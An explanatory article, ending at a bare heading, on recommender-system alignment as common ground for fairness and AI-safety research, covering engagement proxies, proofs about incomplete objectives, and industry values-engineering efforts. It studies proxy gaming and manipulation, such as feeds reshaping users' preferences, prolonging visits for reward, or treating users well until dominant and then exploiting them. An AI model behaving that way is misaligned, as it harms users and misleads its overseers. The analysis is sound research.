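# Recommender system alignment as common ground for fairness and safety researchers

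## How feeds are ranked, and the two research communities

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees and in what order, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube or the products on a shop's front page. Amazon ran the first widely known large recommender system in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies did not adopt the technique until the 2010s, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Most large platforms now rank by engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent.

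Feeds that work this way drew criticism from two groups of researchers who had mostly worked apart. One group studied discrimination and other harms that algorithms were already causing. The other studied AI systems that pursue objectives nobody intended, and worried most about systems more capable than any yet built. From about 2019, some members of both groups worked on feeds together, often through the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley.

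### The ranking pipeline

A platform has too many posts to run its best model on every post for every user, so a rough step that takes little compute first picks out candidates. Narayanan puts the usual number at a few hundred. The pool is larger at X, formerly Twitter, which has published much of its code. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, count roughly 1,500 candidates per request in the 2023 version of the code, about half of them from accounts the user follows.

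A machine-learning model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely the user is to take each action on a list. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found that the default model in X's 2025 code predicts fifteen actions. The model learns almost everything from past behaviour. According to Narayanan, it bases its estimates on how similar users engaged with similar posts, with very little human opinion about what makes a good recommendation.

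The platform now has a row of probabilities for every post and needs a single number to sort by. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ might be the probability of a like and w₁ the number of points a like is worth. The score S is the ranking objective, and the post with the highest S goes to the top, apart from some adjustments. X's code drops posts that are older than 48 hours or that the user has already seen. Unless X has overridden the defaults, the code also multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply. The last step adds advertisements and account suggestions.

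The weights matter a great deal. For example, suppose the platform tracks only likes and replies and has two posts to order.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if like = 1, reply = 10 | Score if like = 1, reply = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

With a reply worth ten likes, B wins easily. With equal weights A wins, narrowly. Nothing about the posts or the user has changed between the two columns. The order flips when a reply is worth 1.2 likes, so any platform that prizes replies even slightly more than that will put B first. (The probabilities are generous. On most platforms, by Narayanan's figures, a user engages with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts, and even on TikTok with only a little over five.)

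Real weights have been far from equal. Twitter's 2023 code gave a reply 13.5 points, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5, so one reply counted for 27 likes. With those weights, B would score 0.83 and A 0.185. In Facebook's 2018 formula, a reshare counted for 30 likes. After Facebook realized in 2019 that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, it cut the reshare weight to 1.5, though comments kept a high weight. Companies often revise their weights and sometimes keep them private. Bekavac and Mayer found that all thirty ranking weights in X's 2025 code were set to zero by default, with the real values stored outside the release. X published weights in August 2026, and Li and Gao report that a reply had fallen to 5 points.

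Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts a platform can check against what users go on to do, from the weights, which are judgements about what each reaction is worth. A company can't work out how many likes a reply should equal by collecting more data about likes and replies, because the answer depends on what the company wants the feed to do.

### Engagement, value and proxies

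People often engage with roughly what they like, and in those cases the weights hardly matter. But engagement differs from value, which is what a person would judge worth having been shown, in three ordinary situations.

A man who sees a post insulting his home town may type a furious reply even though he would rather never have seen the post. The platform records a reply, which under Twitter's 2023 weights counted as much as 27 likes. Publishers know this, and Narayanan quotes a former social media producer for Fox News who said the team deliberately posted divisive material because it drew comments.

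Some headlines leave out the fact that would let a reader decide to ignore them, so she clicks, learns it, and leaves. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) calls this sort of clickbait one of the earliest recognized cases of a recommender going wrong, since systems that rewarded clicks also rewarded headlines that withheld this kind of information.

Watch time goes up when someone who meant to be asleep by eleven watches a fifth video at midnight, even if he regrets it the next morning. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues point to survey research in which many people report watching more television than they endorse on reflection, which suggests that the problem is much older than feeds.

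Engagement still has some value as evidence, though researchers interpret replies, for example, in opposite ways. Narayanan suspects that Facebook's heavy weight on comments favoured quarrels. Li and Gao treat a reply as a thoughtful kind of engagement because it takes reading and writing, while a like takes only a tap. Their data give this view some support. Among tweets about the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, replies made up 46.4% of all replies, retweets and quotes when the tweet linked to a credible source, and 33.0% when it linked to a source of low credibility. Both interpretations can be right, because replies may lean toward better sources on average and still include many hostile ones, and the log records both kinds simply as replies.

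Platforms also collect some signals of dislike. Twitter's 2023 formula gave a high weight to the predicted chance of negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet", as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes. Even so, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking selected for them.

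Platforms use engagement mainly because there is so much of it. A company may want advertising revenue, loyal users or a healthier public debate, but it can't use these goals directly to decide which post to show one person at a given moment. It can use engagement, which is available for every post within seconds. Narayanan cites YouTube researchers who explained in 2016 that they trained on completed watches instead of thumbs up or survey answers because they had orders of magnitude more completed watches.

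Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what its makers want. It stands in for the company's long-run interests and, more loosely, for value to the user. A proxy can track its target quite well until somebody optimizes it hard. Clicks were decent evidence of interest before people started writing headlines to attract them. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time after filling up with misleading thumbnails. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues warn that switching from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to measure.

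### Myopic and long-horizon ranking

The formula above is myopic. It scores each post by the user's next response to it and takes no account of next week. A long-horizon recommender instead chooses items so as to maximize engagement summed over many future steps. If r₁ is engagement now, r₂ engagement at the next step and so on, it maximizes the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

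A myopic ranker and a long-horizon ranker can choose different videos for the same viewer. Suppose video C would keep her watching for 20 minutes tonight but leave her irritated, with a 50% chance of opening the app tomorrow. Video D would keep her watching for 15 minutes, with a 90% chance of her coming back. A visit tomorrow is worth 20 minutes, with no discounting (γ = 1). The myopic ranker picks C because it counts only tonight's viewing. The long-horizon ranker picks D because D is worth 33 minutes over the two days (15 + 0.9 × 20), while C is worth 30 (20 + 0.5 × 20).

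In this case, optimizing over the longer horizon is also better for the viewer, but that is partly luck. The long-horizon system still maximizes engagement, and it would just as readily recommend an item that made her easier to engage next month, whether or not she would welcome the change.

Companies care about the long run, even when their rankers score one response at a time. Narayanan describes a Facebook experiment in which extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Employees needed a long trial on a sample of users to find this, and such trials are too slow for most decisions. Facebook also multiplied scores by a measure of how close the user was to the poster. Narayanan reads this as an attempt to favour friends and family by hand, giving up some immediate engagement for satisfaction that the ranking model could not measure.

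### Fairness and safety, 2016 to 2019

The fairness community studied how algorithms distribute benefits and harms among people and groups. For recommenders, researchers asked whether a system showed job openings to men more often than to women, or whether a music service sent listeners only to artists who were already stars. In 2018 the field gained an annual conference, now called FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), where computer scientists published alongside lawyers and social scientists.

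The safety community was still trying to become an academic field. Its members published at general machine learning conferences, in preprints and on web forums. Their central topic was value alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour fit the values of those on whose behalf it acts. Nobody can write down the right action for every situation in advance, so designers give the system a stand-in objective to pursue. For a feed, it is also unclear whose values should count. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues name users, system designers and society as a whole, whose values can conflict.

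*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes alignment and fairness as overlapping frames. Alignment concerns whether a system does what its designers and users intend, and fairness concerns who gains and who loses. A system can meet one standard and fail the other. A music feed could give its listeners what they would want on reflection and still rank every musician without a record label near the bottom. It could also spread exposure evenly across groups while serving all of them things they regret.

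The two camps made similar complaints about each other. Fairness researchers tended to see talk of superhuman machines as speculative and as a distraction from the people existing software was already hurting. Safety researchers tended to think that correcting bad outputs one at a time left the objective unchanged, and that the objective would matter more as systems grew more capable. These are broad descriptions, and many people fitted neither.

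CHAI belonged firmly to the safety side. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, launched it in August 2016 with colleagues at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, provided $5,555,550 over five years. AI safety was then a marginal subject, and Open Philanthropy said it wanted to help establish it as a field. It also said it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused than Russell on the risks of advanced AI.

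CHAI's stated goal is to turn AI research toward "provably beneficial systems". It reasons that machines will probably outperform people across a wide range of tasks eventually, and that people cannot predict the solutions such machines will find, some of which may do irreversible harm. CHAI therefore wanted researchers to stop measuring success by the ability to achieve any objective, and to work instead on systems whose behaviour is reliably good for people.

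Open Philanthropy's list of research topics for the new center does not include social media feeds, but two of the listed topics bear on them fairly directly: inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what people want from what they do, and the implications of human inconsistency for any account of human values. A program that takes behaviour at face value will infer that a man watching his fifth video at midnight wants a sixth.

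## The case that recommenders are small alignment failures

Feeds gave safety researchers a working example of a problem they had often discussed through thought experiments. Their argument that a recommender is a small alignment failure has four steps:

1. The ranking objective is a proxy for what people value.
2. The recommender optimizes this proxy hard.
3. The proxy leaves out things people care about.
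4. So beyond some point, more optimization makes people worse off.

This argument doesn't depend on the system being clever. The same steps would apply to a far more capable machine with a different flawed objective, which is why safety researchers treated feeds as a small case of the problem they feared.

For feeds, the first three steps are fairly safe, because engagement misses a lot and companies devote many engineers and much computing power to raising it. The conclusion needs more support, because a proxy can leave out a lot and still help. A restaurant guide that scores only the food leaves out noise and price, but most diners who use it probably eat better than they would by picking at random.

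### Russell's account

Stuart Russell gave the argument its best-known form in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He calls the usual way of building AI the standard model, in which people fix an objective and the machine finds the best means to it. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that this model suits artificial settings such as a simulated chessboard, but that people have very little chance of writing down their objectives completely for a system that acts in the real world. *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Russell, compares this problem to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot about his food and his daughter.

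Feeds are Russell's main present-day example. In a passage of the book that Murray quotes in *Algorithms That Change Us*, he grants that the algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" but points out that they directly influence billions of people. Designers expected them to raise clicks by showing people more of what they already liked. Russell thinks they raised clicks by changing the users instead, and he repeated the claim in his 2021 Reith Lectures on BBC radio. According to the New Statesman (2021), he said the algorithms had learned to make users more predictable, because a predictable user is easier to supply with things to click on. Users with more extreme preferences seemed to be more predictable.

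In the book, Russell counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. This is a very strong claim, and in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he says only that the effect may be contributing to polarization and extremism. The four-step argument doesn't need the claim. A feed that keeps a man from sleeping makes him worse off even if his preferences don't change. Whether a recommender gains anything by changing its users is a separate question, and the answer depends on whether the system optimizes over a long horizon.

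Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, which it should start out uncertain about and learn from what people do. It also has to allow for human error. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the example of a machine that watches someone lose at chess. If it assumes the player is perfectly rational, it may conclude that he wanted to lose. A recommender built on Russell's principles would treat a fifth video at midnight as weak evidence of what the viewer wants, because the viewer may be tired. It would also have a reason to let people switch it off, since their wanting to do so suggests that it has misjudged their preferences. Russell admits that the approach has unsolved problems. For example, preferences change, so a machine might gradually mould them into something easier to satisfy.

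Russell also co-wrote a more immediate proposal with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director. They wanted a body like the FDA, the US drug regulator, to run trials of an algorithm's effects on society before a company released it to billions of people. CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019) justified the proposal by arguing that feeds can modify people's preferences.

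### When an incomplete objective does harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when continuing to optimize a proxy must eventually do harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them, but limited resources prevent them all from rising at once. The person gives a machine an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the machine improves that objective for as long as it can.

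Their own example is a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D), and value the total, A + B + C + D. Because users have limited attention and screens have limited space, A² + B² + C² + D² can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximize A + B.

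Suppose the feed starts out in chronological order, with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7. As the system raises A and B together, this happens:

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | Designers' total (A + B + C + D) | Total without revenue (B + C + D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 15 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 9 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 | 7.07 |

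Until A and B reach 5, the system does what its designers hoped, giving up a little diversity and well-being for a lot of revenue and better engagement. After that, the losses grow steeply, and the designers lose 1.86 in total for the last 0.14 gained on the proxy. Someone watching only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout.

The system doesn't stop at the best point because nothing about A + B changes there. As long as diversity is above its minimum, the system can score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed space to raise revenue. So if the process settles, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level.

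The damage in this example is limited because C and D can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is about unlimited damage, and it needs two conditions. One is that every trade-off, pushed far enough, must make things worse. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of achievable states with utility at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Suppose revenue trades against well-being alone, and the first point of revenue lowers well-being by half a point, the next by one, the next by two, doubling each time. Ten points of revenue then lower well-being by 511.5 points. If instead every point of revenue lowered well-being by only half a point, the designers would keep gaining however far they went, and the theorem would not apply.

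The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If well-being can drop only 3.5 points in the doubling example, the system gains three points of revenue and must stop, for a net loss of half a point. Given the first condition, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that for any level of harm, there is a floor low enough that optimization will eventually do at least that much harm. This holds for any optimization algorithm and any choice of included attributes that leaves at least one out.

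Feeds probably don't meet the condition about floors, at least for users. A user can close the app if the feed makes her miserable enough, which limits how bad things can get for her. Her leaving doesn't limit what the feed does to everyone else, for instance through an election.

The theorem also assumes that designers never change their proxy, whereas platforms revise theirs, as YouTube and Facebook did. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision can fix the problem in theory. Each round makes people better off if they keep pointing the system at whatever they currently care about most, and if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. In the table, someone who checked regularly would stop the system or give it a new objective when A and B reached 5. Another fix is for the system to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, though that is hard to arrange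 when nobody can list them all.

But the model has one human, who both sets the objective and bears the results, whereas a company sets its feed's objective and users bear many of the results. The table's last column shows the same feed for a user who gets nothing from the company's revenue. When the feed reaches the designers' ideal, with every attribute at 5, she is back where she began, and by the end she has less than half of what she started with. Even if the company revised its proxy perfectly for its own purposes, she would be no better off than she was with a chronological feed.

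A proxy can also fail by giving even a small reward to a mere means, a problem that *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* analyses. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward but commits the system to a very long time in an ordinary state. A system that maximizes average reward does better by staying at the means and collecting the small reward indefinitely. If a woman opens an app to arrange dinner with a friend, a recommender that gets a small reward for every visit might score higher by prolonging the arrangements than by getting her to dinner.

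This does not show how capable a system must be before a flawed objective becomes dangerous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes will lead a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe. They define catastrophe as doing much worse than a system that acts at random. Random behaviour is safe in their model, as when an untrained robot falls over and stays on the ground. To avoid catastrophe, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The paper also proves that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount makes the same flawed objective produce valuable results.

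Marklund and colleagues note that most known cases of AI systems exploiting loopholes in their objectives are benign, and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. A feed can only choose and order items, so their result gives no reason to expect catastrophe from one. It also gives some reason to doubt that repairing feeds would teach researchers much about highly capable systems, because the usual repair of noticing the harm and changing the objective may not work on them.

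### Vendrov and Nixon's proposal

In May 2019, Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that such repairs would teach researchers a good deal. They published it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good with one's money and career. They thought their strongest argument was that aligning recommenders would help with aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people across most tasks. Because companies had already deployed recommenders widely, researchers could test an idea on them and quickly learn whether it worked.

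Vendrov and Nixon listed five problems that the two kinds of system share. The first was robustness to people who try to manipulate the system. Intelligence agencies and search-optimization firms constantly attack recommenders, with resources no internal test team could match. The second was learning values from language. They thought language carried more information per second than any other signal an individual could give a machine, and perhaps better information too, since people learn many of their values from stories and moral claims.

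Human feedback is also scarce, so a system might have to make good use of a few careful judgements alongside many careless ones. Recommenders have both. A system also has to communicate in both directions, explaining its choices and asking what people meant. The last item was human factors, meaning people's biases and the limits of what they can judge about themselves. For studying these, recommenders offered the largest existing record of real human decisions and billions of users, many of whom might be willing to try something experimental.

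Vendrov and Nixon then put numbers on the problem, while saying that they were very speculative. They took 2.4 billion hours a day as the time people spent on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, which comes to 100 million person-years every year. They guessed that aligned recommenders would make this time 1% better. So unaligned ones cost 1 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) annually, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. (The usage figures they cite add up to about 2.1 billion hours, but the 1% is a much bigger source of error.)

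Vendrov's estimate for AGI is odder. 80,000 Hours had estimated that doubling the effort on AI safety, then about $10 million a year, would cut the risk from AI by about 1%. Vendrov guessed that solving recommender alignment would solve 1 to 10% of the general alignment problem, and he multiplied the two figures to get a 0.01 to 0.1% cut in risk. He doesn't explain why they should be multiplied, and it's hard to see why solving as much as a tenth of the problem would remove at most a thousandth of the risk. If we accept his figures and 80,000 Hours' estimate that 3 billion QALYs a year are at stake, the benefit is 300,000 to 3 million QALYs a year, roughly the size of the direct benefit.

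Vendrov wrote that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything". He and Nixon could imagine the share of the general problem being 0.1% or 90%, and they put a roughly 30% chance on their whole picture being wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis. They thought companies hadn't already solved the problem because the research was too risky for any one firm to fund, but that firms would invest heavily once somebody showed that aligned recommenders were practical and profitable. Ten to thirty researchers working for three to five years might make that happen three years sooner.

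They also described ways the work could backfire. If feeds came to seem wise and kind, people might trust AI systems in general too much, and then hand decisions to more capable systems even though the same techniques no longer worked on them. A company could also use a tool for reducing anger to increase it. And a system that is only partly aligned might suppress anger that people ought to feel, for example about the failures to plan for Hurricane Katrina.

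### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, was unpersuaded. In a comment on the post, he went through the four sources behind its claims that recommenders were addictive and damaged relationships, thinking and politics. Two were news articles, which he disregarded. One was a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and he saw no connection between it and harm to relationships. The last linked phones to reduced cognitive capacity, and Shah asked why recommenders should be the cause when it could just as easily be email. He wasn't convinced that recommenders were harmless either. But he argued that without a definite problem to fix, nobody could tell whether a given change would help or hurt, so its expected value was probably low.

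Shah thought that anyone who cared mainly about AGI should do whatever seemed best for AGI alignment directly, and he didn't expect that to be recommender work.

In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note to the post, conceding that the evidence tying concrete harms to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative" but saying their main argument didn't depend on it much. Researchers have since run much better studies of harm. Vendrov maintained that some changes would be good in most circumstances, whether or not feeds were doing damage. He suggested optimizing for what people judge worthwhile after reflection, letting them state their wishes in ordinary language, and opening recommenders' internals to researchers.

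Shah replied that each of these could go wrong. A model trained on a few thousand reflective judgements might give high scores to terrible things unlike anything in its training data. People might strip out all their "unvirtuous fun" and then abandon a service they had liked. They might use a language interface to find endless evidence that their political opponents were awful. Researchers who looked inside a recommender would find biases, since every algorithm is biased by some measure, and the bad publicity might force the company to drop the recommender. Shah also asked why altruists would do better than the companies' own staff unless the companies' incentives were causing real harm.

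These are only hypotheticals, but they undercut the idea that any move toward reflective preferences is safe. Vendrov had less to say to Shah's point about AGI and only repeated that researchers could learn from recommenders which ways of interacting with AI turn out well. That reply was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because researchers can now study chatbots with very large numbers of users.

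### Measuring alignment

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender raised a more basic difficulty in the same comments. He didn't know what it would mean for a recommender to be aligned, because he didn't know how to measure it. He was certain that people preferred Netflix's suggestions to random ones, so in that sense the system was already aligned. Few users rate anything, and he asked whether, if Netflix followed people's stated preferences and more of them cancelled, the company should conclude that they truly preferred to have no subscription. Netflix earns money from subscriptions rather than viewing time, so he thought it could be misaligned only if people's spending differed from what they wanted.

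As a minimal test, one commenter proposed asking whether a user is better off because the recommender exists. Others suggested surveys, or experiments that gave less weight to ratings from late in a viewing session. These would help, but each relies on treating one signal as closer to the truth than the rest, and the engineer had asked how anyone could know that.

In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, Carvalho (2022) avoided the difficulty by simulating a society in which he could define what was good. Each user in his network either cooperates or defects in a game with every neighbour. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Users tend to copy neighbours who score higher. A user connected to a defector can try to replace that neighbour, and the recommender picks the replacement.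 Carvalho counted these replacements as engagement and the final share of cooperators as the social good. He trained some recommenders to maximize engagement and others to maximize cooperation.

Carvalho concluded that engagement maximizers generally lead to worse outcomes, but not always. They left few cooperators in networks of 10, 100 and 500 users, but in networks of 30 the best of them left about half the users cooperating, which was high compared with other recommenders.

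The general result is partly built into the model. Users look for a new neighbour only when they have a defector to replace, so a society made up only of cooperators produces no engagement. Some real engagement is a reaction to bad behaviour, such as an angry reply to an insult, but much of it comes from people enjoying themselves.

Carvalho also let 1,000 users switch between recommenders by copying more successful neighbours. He couldn't train systems at that size, so he used simple rules instead. A rule that suggested random cooperators represented the aligned recommender, and one that suggested random users represented the engagement maximizer. When all users had the engagement rule, 6% ended up cooperating, compared with 52% under the aligned rule. When a tenth of users started with the aligned rule and the rest with the engagement rule, more than half of the others switched to the aligned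 rule, and 47% of users ended up cooperating. Users in this mixed group also replaced neighbours almost six times as often as they did under the engagement rule alone, so engagement rose along with cooperation.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes competition will fix feeds, but the experiment's rules could not adapt to their rivals. Carvalho suspects that a recommender trained under competition might learn to treat users well until it had won most of them over, and then exploit them.

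## Projects to build human values into ranking, 2019–2022

Carvalho could decide what counted as good in his simulation, which companies can't do for real users. Still, by 2020 several companies had tried to build particular values into their rankings, such as honest headlines or a fair chance for unknown musicians. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Jonathan Stray, Steven Adler and Dylan Hadfield-Menell collected these attempts and asked what they lacked. Stray and Adler worked at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups. Hadfield-Menell, who also worked on the proof about incomplete objectives, was at Berkeley and CHAI. They presented the first version of the paper at a 2020 workshop on participatory machine learning.

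That version named three authors, and the 2021 version added two more, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon. According to a footnote in the 2021 version, their employer had decided to withhold their names from earlier versions, but the footnote doesn't name the employer or give a reason. Vendrov and Nixon had signed their 2019 forum post, with a disclaimer that the views in it were not their employers'. The first academic paper of the programme they had called for came out about a year later, and its readers could not tell that they had contributed. The two versions are almost the same. One of the few additions is a remark that many problems with recommenders ease when users make more of the decisions, as they do with search engines and online shops.

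### Values engineering

Stray and colleagues found one routine behind most of the cases, which they called values engineering. It has three steps:

1. Identification: staff notice something that users should see less of, or more of, and define it.
2. Operationalization: they find a way to detect it automatically, usually by training a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) on examples that people have labelled.
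3. Adjustment: they change the ranking so that it becomes rarer or more common.

Companies first tried to detect clickbait with simple measures. Yahoo and Facebook used dwell time, which is how long someone stays on a page before returning to the feed. A reader who returns after three seconds probably didn't find what the headline promised. Facebook also used the ratio of clicks to shares. These measures miss a lot of clickbait, since a slow slideshow also keeps people on the page. Facebook and the news app Flipboard later trained classifiers on headlines that people had labelled as clickbait. Stray and colleagues report that the classifiers work better, and credit the larger amount of human judgement and the more flexible model.

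Spotify's case is harder because people disagree about what is fair to musicians. The service has to satisfy artists as well as listeners, and a few stars tend to get most of the attention. Spotify's researchers defined a playlist as fair if it contains songs by artists at different levels of popularity, which a computer can check. This definition is narrow because it considers only popularity, so a playlist with no women on it could pass. Read loosely, it would also allow a playlist with nine songs by stars and one by an unknown.

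A music service could apply this definition at three points. During training, engineers could have the model maximize playlist fairness as well as listening time. At launch, they could track fairness across the whole service and favor changes that raise it. At serving, they could edit each playlist just before the listener gets it, replacing one song by a star with one by a lesser-known artist. This last step is probably the easiest to add, but the model would still rank stars higher.

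The routine works less well for misinformation, because checking a video may require finding a witness. Platforms mostly train models to recognize near-copies of items fact-checkers have already debunked, or to rate whole websites and accounts.

### Four proposals

Stray and colleagues thought values engineering had worked for various problems, but only one at a time. Companies tend to act after a problem has spread, and each repair takes months or years of user research, labelling and training. They argued that this process cannot serve billions of people in millions of communities.

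Designers notice the problems that affect them and their friends, and they define those problems by their own moral views. If nobody on the team speaks Somali, a feed full of scams in Somali may stay that way for a long time. Stray and colleagues give no data for this claim, though it is very likely true. They made four proposals.

One proposal was for recommender designers to use better measures of what is good for people. Governments already measure well-being by combining how people say they feel ("I am tired"), what they say they did ("I went to work today") and statistics such as the unemployment rate. Stray and colleagues wanted designers to borrow from these measures, and they also wanted standard tests for each kind of recommender.

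They also wanted the people affected to take part in the design. Their example is a system by Lee and others that matched donated food with volunteer drivers and recipients. Drivers, donors, recipients and nonprofit staff each helped to build a model of their own views, and the models then voted on what the system should do by the Borda rule, which gives points for rank. Suppose three food banks could take a delivery:

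| | Drivers | Donors | Recipients | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food bank X | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Food bank Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Food bank Z | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Y wins because nobody ranked it last, even though only the staff ranked it first. Lee and others reported that their system distributed food better and that people thought it was fairer. A food charity can list its stakeholders fairly easily, but a feed with two billion users affects many people who have never opened it. Stray and colleagues admit that it is hard to work out who should have a say and how to settle their conflicts.

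A third proposal was to build systems that learn values through interaction. The most troubling recommenders tend to have passive interfaces, such as endless scrolling, where the system has to infer what people want from traces of their behavior. Stray and colleagues suggested borrowing methods from alignment research, such as inverse reward design, which treats a designer's written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted rather than as the goal itself.

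The last approach was to rely on people's considered judgements. A service might show a user a summary of what she watched last month, give her time to think, and ask how happy she is with her viewing. Shah's objection to training on a few thousand reflective judgements applies here too.

### The Partnership on AI

Much of this work took place at the Partnership on AI, where Stray warned in April 2020, in *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, that optimizing for the wrong thing can do a lot of harm. The post carries a notice that Facebook and Google, which it discusses, help fund the Partnership. In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, published by that November, Stray documented two cases in which a large platform seemed to have changed its system with users' well-being in mind. YouTube began using measures of user satisfaction around 2015, and Facebook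 added well-being measures in 2017. So companies were already doing some of what the researchers wanted before this work began.

In September 2020 the Partnership held a workshop on recommenders for 40 people, including researchers, product managers, journalists and policy experts. *Beyond Engagement* (Stray, 2021) lists the ideas that came out of it, including controls that users can understand, surveys to refine the choice of content, payment to users for their data, and a marketplace where people could choose between feeds. The Partnership also published a bibliography of recommender alignment. *If We Want Platforms to Think Beyond Engagement* (Leibowicz, Moon Sehat and colleagues, 2021) took up the next problem, which was to decide what platforms should aim for. In October 2025 it was still the newest post on the Partnership's page for ranking.

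### Choices and preferences

In March 2022 Stray published an essay with Luke Thorburn and Pri Bengani disputing the claim, often made by engineers, that people want what they choose. Its main point, according to CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), is that we can't learn what people want or what is best for them by watching their choices. Four CHAI researchers gave feedback on the essay.

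In a 2022 survey of the field, Stray and colleagues point out that people's choices may not reflect what they value, because they may be uninformed, coerced or addicted when they choose. An employee may feel obliged to like every post his boss writes, for example. People may also have lowered their expectations, or want something that isn't on offer. A woman who would love to read about her town council can't click on posts about it if her feed never shows her any, and a system that learns from her clicks will infer that she isn't interested.

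Survey answers depend on the wording of the question, some people say what they think will look good, and groups differ in how they answer. So a survey is another proxy, though its errors probably differ from those of clicks. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, challenge the deeper assumption that satisfying people's preferences makes a recommender good for them. They argue that recommenders lack a coherent normative foundation.

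### The 2022 synthesis

The survey *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* was the largest of these projects. It came out as a preprint in July 2022 and in *ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems* in 2024. Of the journal version's 22 authors, nine worked at universities, eight at companies (four at Meta, two at Spotify and one each at Google and Adobe), three at nonprofits and two at the BBC. Their fields included computer science, law, psychology, journalism and political science. Hadfield-Menell came from alignment research, while Michael Ekstrand of Drexel University had written an overview of fairness in recommenders. Spandana Singh moved from New America's Open Technology Institute, a think tank, to Meta between the two versions.

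Stray and colleagues treated alignment, fairness, human rights and the other frameworks as all being about values, which they defined as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", and didn't try to reconcile them. When asked why they didn't write about harms instead, they answered that a system that only avoids harm may still do little good, and that a designer who rules out bad content still has to choose from what remains. For example, a news app that excludes false stories still needs a way to order thousands of true ones.

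Stray and colleagues merged four earlier compilations into a list of values and discussed it with about 40 people at a Partnership on AI workshop. Of the 29 participants whose backgrounds are known, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities. Almost all participants were based in the United States, so the team added ideas from elsewhere, including African traditions that emphasize the bonds between people. The final list has 32 entries.

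| Theme | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3 | control, agency |
| Well-being | 11 | mental health, connection, entertainment |
| Legal and human rights | 7 | privacy, freedom of expression, fairness |
| Public discourse | 5 | accuracy, diversity, constructive discourse |
| Safety | 1 | safety and security |
| Societal values | 5 | labour, tradition, environmental sustainability |

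Many of these values conflict. Suppose a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and there is evidence that diet videos worsen such disorders, but she keeps asking for them. Showing her the videos would respect her control over the feed, but refusing might protect her health. Stray and colleagues raise this case but don't resolve it.

### Raising political diversity

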